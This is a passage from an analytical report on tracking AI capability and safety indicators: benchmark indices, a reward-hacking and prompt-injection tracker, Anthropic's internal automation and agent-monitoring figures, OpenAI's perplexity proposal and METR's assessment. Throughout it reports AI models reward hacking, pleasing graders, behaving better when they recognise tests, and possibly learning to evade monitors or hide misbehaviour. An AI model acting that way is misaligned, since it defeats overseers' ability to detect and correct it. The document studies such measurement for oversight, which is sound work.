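But the result is sensitive to small changes in the first model's score. If that model had completed 98% of the old test, four more exercises out of 200, the estimated gap in difficulty between the tests would grow by 0.7 units, equivalent to a rise from 30% to 47% on the new test. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument that is sensitive only over a certain range. In item response theory, a question's information about capability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. A developer would therefore need about 13 times as many questions at a score of 98% as at 50% for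 the same precision.

Epoch AI estimates all the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes together and gives a range for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on everything would not qualify, so someone still has to produce new tests.

### What the index assumes and hides

The central assumption of the Epoch Capabilities Index is that one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. This is a serious limitation for a safety committee, because the index would barely move if a model improved sharply at hacking but not at other things. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with a score for each of four skills, partly because some tests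 are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for fields such as software engineering and hacking. These indices use test difficulties from the broader calculation, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using them to assess long-term trends within a field. That warning applies to the use a safety committee would most want, tracking hacking ability over several years.

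The method also assumes that a test is equally difficult for every model. If its questions leak into training data, the test becomes easier for later models, and the leak shows up in the index as a gain in capability. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the bias from developers publishing only their best scores. It has no similar way to correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more.

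The measured rate of progress depends on the formula assumed for the scores. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that benchmark scores may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. Stretching the lower half of the scale would preserve every model's rank but could make the acceleration disappear. Epoch's best reply is that METR's time horizon, which is measured in a different unit, also accelerated in 2024, though by 40% instead of 90%.

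The index's uncertainty would also be a problem for a quarterly report. The best model's score rises by 14 points a year, or about 3.5 points per quarter. In Epoch's table from around the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152, with a 90% interval from 149 to 157. Its predecessor GPT-5, released four months earlier, scored 150, which is within that interval, so the index alone could not show whether OpenAI's newest model was more capable.

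Old scores also change, because Epoch recalculates the whole series when it adds data. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in another. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep the same scores, because Epoch fixes the scale by setting them at 130 and 150. A committee that used the index would have to save each edition.

Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch has full rights over the index. Anthropic keeps its own version with internal tests, and hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI* that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

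### Safety tests that measured capability

If a single capability score predicts how models do on most tests, it may predict their safety scores too. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*. For many models, they used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on common capability tests into one capability score, the weighted sum that captures the most variation across models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

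Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. The Brier score, for example, is meant to show whether a model's stated confidence is justified, but it also improves as more capable models get more answers right. A measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy was much less closely related to capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

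A safety test whose scores correlate strongly with capability adds little to a set that already tracks capability. The test may still be valid, since more capable models may really be more truthful. A weak correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is good, because random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

The finding about the BBQ bias benchmark in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests that the problem persisted in 2026. But safety and capability rankings can differ. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose researchers worked on *Safetywashing*, now runs its own dashboard of models. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model on nearly all general capability tests, but behind other leading models on safety. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable and ranked first on safety. Safety tests that correlate less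 with capability are therefore possible, though comparing two models can't show how strong the remaining correlation is.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Some cover *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, and *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. Others cover manipulative design, ideological bias and excessive use of tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. The set concentrates on behaviour and safeguards, and mixes problems that could lead to serious harm with matters of cost and fairness.

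The results varied enormously, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| | Reward hacking | Prompt injection within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Among the worst results | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Google made both the model that best resisted prompt injection and one of the models that cheated most. A single safety grade for each company would hide this difference. Scores also vary widely enough that these tests can still distinguish between models, at least for now.

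Differences among the best models are less certain. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios for reward hacking, and a model that cheated every time in just one of them would score 4%. The gap between Astra (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) could therefore come from a single scenario.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who breaks a model's safeguards 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts would break them about 14% of the time within 100. Real attackers can keep trying, and the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

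A good score for behaviour is also harder to interpret than a good score for capability. TheZvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra warns users about reward hacking and says the model is good at pleasing AI graders, although it had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The difference could be due to different tasks, or to the model behaving better when it recognises a test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learnt to hide it.

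Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter had joined its board, and OpenAI's model did best on reward hacking. Neither tie shows the results are biased, but both are good reasons for someone else to repeat the tests.

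### Is safety tracked as continuously as capability?

The Frontier Hazard Tracker has produced only one set of readings so far, which can't show a trend. Public records of capability go back much further. METR's series covers models released since 2019, and Epoch's includes some models from 2021.

Concordia AI produces the closest thing to a regular public series on safety, a monitoring platform it launched with a report for the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers.

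Other projects rank models or companies but don't necessarily keep a series. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents an independent measure of safeguard strength. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs more than 1,000 harmful prompts with harmless ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that more companies were testing for severe risks but that the tests had weak validity.

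Safety is also harder to track than an ability like solving equations, because a model's resistance to attack depends on what attackers try. If a tracker keeps testing the same attacks, developers can train their models to resist them. If it uses new ones, readers can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the models or the attacks.

Testing an old, unchanged model each year can help separate changes in the attacks from changes in the models. Suppose last year's attacks succeeded against the old model 10% of the time and this year's succeed 20% of the time. The attacks have become stronger by 0.8 log-odds. If this year's attacks succeed against a new model 10% of the time, last year's would have succeeded against it about 4.7% of the time. The published figure would be 10% in both years, although the new model is about twice as hard to attack.

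This calculation assumes that the new attacks are stronger by the same amount against both models, which may not hold if they target a weakness that only one has. Using several old models would be safer, and evaluators would need permanent access to them.

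## Measurements that AI developers take of their own work

Outsiders can test a model after its developer releases it, but they can't see how the developer is building the next one or how much of that work AI agents do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies. The benchmarks closest to research work also quickly stop being useful. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

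### What outsiders proposed

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for more systematic collection of existing indicators and for new ones. It judged the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and noted that nearly all of it came from patchy, voluntary company releases.

Two months later, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed 14 metrics. Five require experiments on AI systems, two are surveys of staff, three monitor daily work, and four describe the organisation.

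| Type | Metric | What it captures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests leave out unclear goals and coordination between projects |
| Experiment | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Experiment | Planted sabotage | The share of attempts that oversight catches | An AI told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
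| Experiment | Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive or sabotage | Models recognise the tests |
| Experiment | Computing efficiency | How much less computing power a given score needs each year | The cause of the gain stays unknown |
| Survey | Staff views on productivity | The speed-up that researchers report | People misjudge their own gains |
| Survey | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in, for example, launching a training run | Researchers may understate it to protect their reputations |
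| Daily work | Researchers' time | A shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI | Company priorities also change how people spend their time |
| Daily work | Defects in AI-generated work | Errors at each level of human review | Reviewers may catch people's errors more easily than AI's |
| Daily work | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage real work or hide misbehaviour | Undetected attempts are missing |
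| Organisation | Headcount and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the work | Hiring also follows funding |
| Organisation | Distribution of computing power | A shift towards running agents inside the company | Customer demand also changes it |
| Organisation | Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |
| Organisation | Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

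Several of these metrics help estimate an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and the company may employ fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

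The defect rate tracks the gap most directly, but it also takes the most effort to measure. Someone has to label which work came from AI, record what kind of review it had, and wait for errors to surface. Permission lists and surveys are much easier to start with. If a company stopped there, its indicators would show measurability drift from the first selection, because the company would know what its agents are allowed to do but have no figure for how often their work goes wrong.

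Many of the 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* are lagging indicators, so a worrying trend may appear when there is little time left to act. Companies also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention. The paper suggests that outside organisations corroborate the results, and that governments collect the more sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals protects trade secrets, but it can hide one badly run company.

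Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed that companies report their highest internal scores on a calendar schedule. This would close a gap in release testing. For example, a developer might have a model in January that completes 70% of a hacking test, use it internally, and release it in June. The highest published score might stay at 45% for those five months if developers report only at release, but a scheduled report in March would include the 70% score.

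Reporting only the highest score among several versions of a model tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points too high. With 100 versions, the excess is about 9 points. A developer that trained more versions each quarter than the last could therefore report rising scores without any progress, unless it retested the top-scoring version on new tasks.

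### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's own research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report the main figures.

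| Measurement | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude leads | 26% (under 1% in February) | August 2026 |
| Research work in which Claude collaborates or leads | More than 90% | August 2026 |
| Agents' actions that pass through a monitor before they take effect | 100%, usually within seconds | August 2026 |
| Agents' decisions that the monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000 | August 2026 |
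| Transcripts flagged afterwards for more automated review | About 100,000, or 1 to 2 per 1,000 | Per week |
| Cases escalated to people | About 50 | Per week |
| Share of AI research computing power used for safety | About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 |
| The same share for research that AI carries out | About 12% | 13–20 July 2026 |

#### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL). At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, works out what to do, and tests and deploys the solution without human involvement. Anthropic has found no area of its research at AL5.

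To calculate the index, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate how automated the work was. This method is useful for a standing set because a company can use old records to calculate a new indicator for earlier periods. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a series that starts in August 2025.

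The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and most of the work lies close to it. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 75 are really at AL3 and 20 at AL4. If the rating model wrongly rates 8% of the AL3 tasks as AL4, it will report 26% at AL4 instead of 20%. A constant error would barely affect the trend, but if Anthropic replaced the rating model with a newer one that gave higher ratings, the index would rise without any change in the work. People could rate a random sample of tasks each time as a check, and a new rating model could first rate a fixed set of old tasks, providing an overlap for splicing the old and new series.

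The index also leaves open how much faster research is going. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI R&D automation at two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, compressed into one. That is a doubling of speed, whereas the index measures a division of labour. Their relationship is far from a straight line. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, then

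speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*).

At 26%, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A five-point rise would add only about 7% to the speed, while a rise from 90% to 95% would double it. The real relationship is more complicated, since agents take time and also help with work they don't lead. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes the same point about bottlenecks, that automating the last step that depends on people could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

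Risk could also rise while the index stays flat if AI took over a few important decisions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a concern that AI will start to make more consequential choices, such as the direction of research. Choosing a direction takes far fewer hours than writing code, so a measure of volume would barely change. The survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions would show this shift sooner.

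Finally, the index may soon need revising. The share of work at AL3 or above has already passed 90%. If the odds of a task being at AL4 keep growing as fast as they did between February and August, the AL4 share will also pass 90% by February 2027. This projection is crude, but it is enough to justify preparing a finer division of AL4 now, while the rating model can still apply both versions to the same records.

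#### What a low rate of blocked actions means

About 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The monitor there blocks roughly 21 in a million of their decisions. The rate could be this low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses most of their misbehavior.

| | Good agents, strong monitor | Bad agents, weak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per million | 20 | 180 |
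| Share of them that the monitor blocks | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful actions blocked per million | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless actions blocked per million | 3 | 3 |
| All blocked actions per million | 21 | 21 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead, per billion decisions | 2,000 | 162,000 |

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so the bottom row corresponds to about a month of work. If agents learnt to evade the monitor, a company could move from the left column to the right one while its published rate stayed the same.

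Engineers could tell the two cases apart by planting sabotage. If they instruct agents to attempt 100 harmful actions and the monitor blocks 90, the left column is more plausible. A board should therefore see this detection rate beside the blocking rate. Instructed sabotage may be clumsier than real sabotage, which would make the detection rate look too good, but a fall from 90% to 60% would still be a clear warning.

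Coverage of 100% cannot rise, but a fall would still show that some agents were not being monitored. However, the figures cover only one platform, so they would leave out agents that moved to another unless Anthropic also counted agents working elsewhere.

The number of escalated cases is harder still to interpret. If one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, 100,000 flagged transcripts a week imply a total of 50 to 100 million. People see about 50 transcripts a week. A number that small may reflect how many cases the reviewers have time for, in which case it would stay at 50 even if the number of serious cases tripled. The reviewers could test this by recording how serious each case is. If the fiftieth is as serious as the first, other serious cases probably fall just below the cut-off.

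Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts could miss many problems. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 has a problem. With 50 million transcripts a week, up to about 50,000 could still have one.

#### Computing power for safety

Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, which could make it important in any agreement to slow development. An auditor can check a data centre's records more easily than a judgement about who led a task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates data on computing power as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and strategy. That may explain why Anthropic published shares of its computing power rather than totals.

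A single week is a weak basis for a series. If a large training run starts the following Monday and doubles total use, the safety share falls from 6% to 3% even though the safety teams' use hasn't changed. Reporting a whole quarter would smooth this out. Safety research could also fall behind while its share stayed at 6%. If total computing power grows tenfold, safety research gets ten times as much, but it may not produce ten times as many results, and it has more capable models to deal with.

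According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power, and describes its estimates as conservative. What counts as safety work also depends on the definition, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it easier to sell too. A company under pressure to show 10% could reach that figure by relabelling projects as safety work.

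#### Compared with what outsiders asked for

Anthropic's figures cover the extent of automation and part of how computing power is distributed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* does not list Anthropic's split between safety and other research among its categories for computing power, but the split is relevant to one of the paper's main concerns, whether safety research keeps pace. The blocking rate is a rough substitute for a count of subversion incidents, although a monitor may also block honest mistakes. None of the headline figures measures how often AI-generated work passed review with a defect.

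Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This share is easy to count, but it covers the whole company, most of which does not build AI models. It also gives a routine test file the same weight as a change to a training method with the same number of lines.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Anthropic's index measures who does the research but gives little information about how far the research has progressed. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement with the opposite strengths. In an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company disclosed how well its models predict text and proposed the figure as a common measure for all developers.

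A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss, is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* before seeing it. Suppose the model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07. A lower value means better predictions. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this number, here about 2.9.

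The third column below converts OpenAI's values into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
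| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

These figures are based on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot, which a standing set requires. Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress. He accepts that it is a poor test of older models such as GPT-2, which were trained on different data.

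#### Why it might outlast benchmarks

One log-perplexity series covers every OpenAI model since GPT-3.5. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, and the older models would score close to zero on most current benchmarks. Log-perplexity doesn't need new questions as models improve, because a model can keep assigning a slightly higher probability to the right token until it reaches the limit of what is predictable.

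It also takes little computation and doesn't require a grader's judgement. Developers measure it on the *base model*, the model produced by *pretraining*, which teaches it to predict a huge body of text. The base model has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant or agent, so deliberate underperformance is probably less of a problem than in behaviour tests.

#### What it misses

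Pachocki himself names four weaknesses of the measure: developers use different data, it corresponds to no particular task, it does not capture progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value.

The record since 2023 suggests the third is serious. According to TheZvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from teaching models to reason and from other training after the base model was finished. Epoch's capabilities index rose faster after reasoning models arrived, while log-perplexity hardly changed. A board relying on log-perplexity alone would have seen little change during one of the fastest stretches of progress so far.

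OpenAI's only real answer to this objection is its proposal to use perplexity together with other measurements. It argues that pretraining creates new abilities and later training mostly brings them out. Even if this is true, a safety committee cares about the abilities people can use, whichever stage produced them.

Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a new file, so log-perplexity has a floor. In this invented calculation, only the part above the floor can still shrink. Because the floor is unknown, the size of each step is hard to judge.

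| If the floor is | Above the floor at 0.76 | Above the floor at 0.70 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 38% |

The same fall of 0.06 could be a modest advance or a very large one. Pachocki expects that as perplexity nears its floor, smaller improvements in it will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. So the curve might flatten just when models are improving fastest, even though a flattening curve would normally reassure a board.

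The method of splitting text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose one method splits a passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. Two models that predict the passage equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 200, would score 0.80 and 1.00 per token. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and TheZvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer tokens, an uncorrected graph would make progress look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. TheZvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of held-out text is small.

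If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, a later model trained in a similar way might predict that code well because it resembles its own writing. Using only code from before the company adopted AI agents would avoid this problem.

#### Microsoft's comparable figure

Microsoft soon reported 0.819 for the base model of MAI-2. It used OpenAI's evaluation text, with permission, and split it into tokens the same way, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, said MAI-2 was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

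The comparison shows that a shared measurement is technically possible, but other developers would find it harder. Suleyman pointed out that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text is a special case. He suggested that companies whose models use different tokens report *bits per byte*, which divides by the text's size in bytes rather than its number of tokens. In the example above, if the passage takes up 1,000 bytes, both models score 0.29.

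Developers would also need to measure perplexity on a common text. OpenAI's code may favour models trained on similar code, and it becomes more likely to end up in someone's training data as more companies hold copies. A neutral organisation could keep a secret text and run each company's base model on it, if the companies gave it access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model that predicts text well will also predict common mistakes.

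The absolute values matter less if each company only wants to track its own progress. TheZvi argues that companies should publish their figures even if nobody can compare them at first. Cotra also called on other developers to follow OpenAI's example.

### From tracking a number to limiting it

In addition to disclosure, OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. More limits would follow. The proposal has the same structure as the paired thresholds of Campos and colleagues, with perplexity as the risk indicator and the milestone as the control. According to PYMNTS, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

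Any specific limit would be hard to justify. Nobody has a risk model that links log-perplexity to harm, and Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. A limit of 0.70 would rest on the observation that surprising things happened at 0.76. That may be reason enough for caution, but a developer at 0.71 will ask why it has to stop there.

A limit would also give a company a reason to make its log-perplexity look worse than it is. It has no such reason now, because a low figure makes it look good. Under a limit, it could keep the official figure high by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program later. It could also shift effort to post-training, as the multitask argument predicts. The long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 shows how much progress is possible that way.

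Other quantities have different weaknesses.

| What the limit applies to | Advantage | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Easiest for outsiders to verify | More efficient training methods |
| Log-perplexity | Takes account of efficiency gains in pretraining | Progress after pretraining; a change in the training data |
| The share of research that AI leads | Closest to the worry about AI improving itself | Nominal human approval; relabelled tasks |

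A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to computing power as the basis for a limit, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would let that acceleration continue. Combining the two measures would make evasion harder, since a developer would have to find gains that need little extra computing power and leave the base model's predictions unchanged.

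IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for activities. Its proposal first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks. If a company crosses a threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff from those activities to others, such as running existing models and building applications for them. The company would still have profitable work, which may make it more willing to report a breach. But the policy would depend on the classification of activities as heavily as the perplexity limit depends on one number, and the classification is easier to dispute.

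An agreement between developers to coordinate the pace of progress would also change the indicators that companies now publish. Anthropic says it would expect its own three measurements to shift. A fall in the share of work that Claude leads might then mean that Anthropic was complying, or only that its staff were describing their work differently.

A developer can use perplexity without an industry agreement. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to degrade further as log-perplexity falls, partly because models will recognise tests more often. A safety committee could review its behaviour tests each time log-perplexity falls by 0.03, before relying on them again. When progress is uneven, tying revisions of the indicator set to model progress is more sensible than revising it at fixed intervals.

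### Keeping the figures up to date

A developer's measurements can show change over time only if it keeps publishing them. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to provide ongoing safety results, in addition to the reports that accompany new models. The hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. It did not cover the capabilities that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, so even if OpenAI kept it up to date, the hub would leave out the risks that the company considers most severe.

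OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically but did not say how often, so nobody can say that an update is late. The simplest check on a page like this is to compare the newest model it covers with the newest model on sale. A second check is whether older models stay on the page, with scores from the same version of each test. If the company replaces a test and deletes the old results, even frequent updates will not show a trend.

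Anthropic plans to publish its three measurements regularly and to have embedded outside evaluators monitor them. Campbell reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the measurements and third parties could validate the results. Business Today notes that there is no standard method yet, so figures from two companies would not be comparable. Microsoft has committed to sharing its pretraining progress on a common text. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a report within weeks on how fast the company is progressing internally and how that compares with the Responsible Scaling Policy.

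Companies have several reasons to withhold figures. McCandlish defended extensive redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. OpenAI had the same concern about its perplexity figures but published them anyway. Anthropic may still be right, since a single score reveals less than an explanation of what is driving the improvement.

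Securities law may be another obstacle to publishing. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and TheZvi writes that it was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which new disclosures are legally risky. Investors might ask why such an important figure was missing from the prospectus. A company that reported the same measurements every quarter from the start would probably face fewer such questions, because it would not have to decide each time whether to publish.

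## What an outside assessment inside Anthropic found

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The assessment covers one company and one risk. It is useful for anyone maintaining a set of indicators because METR could compare several measures of the same speed-up, and the results ranged from 1.4 to 12 times.

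### What METR could see and publish

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and counts of code changes. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a few pieces of data. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it had to rely on Anthropic's records for their scores.

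Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version includes a table of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

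### Why the estimates differ

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those that software or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

| Indicator | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code that staff merged, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Volume of code, compared with the time before coding agents |
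| Survey of 130 staff, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Staff's estimates of their own output with the Mythos Preview model |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model |
| AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before |
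| The same calculation with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Growth of benchmark scores across companies |

#### From a faster person to a faster company

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff had put little effort into their answers, and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

People also tend to report how much faster AI makes them, when the company needs to know how much more valuable it makes their work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some of the extra work may be work nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

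Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses one interpretation of Anthropic's March survey. Under this interpretation, AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The essay considers this very unlikely. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, and that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated productivity, as The Decoder reported.

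Even an accurate figure for individuals would not show how fast models improve, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Economists often describe such a combination with a formula in which, if computing power stays on its old path,

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of researchers)^*a*,

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of researchers' work relative to computing power. If *a* is 0.3 (an invented value), researchers who work 12 times as fast produce progress that is 2.1 times as fast. The polls and the benchmark scores could then both be right.

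The same formula shows why the polls are a poor measure to track over time. In October, staff reported twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With *a* at 0.3, a rise from 6 to 12 would make progress only 23% faster. A committee that tracked the polls would see the reported gain double, but without knowing *a* it could not tell how much faster progress had become.

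Extra code also has to be converted into researchers' output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the extra code was as good and as concise as the old code, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. In the example, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 23%, too little to distinguish reliably from noise in the benchmark scores.

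#### How firm is 1.9?

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for chance but not for every reasonable way to do the calculation. When METR did the calculation in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9.

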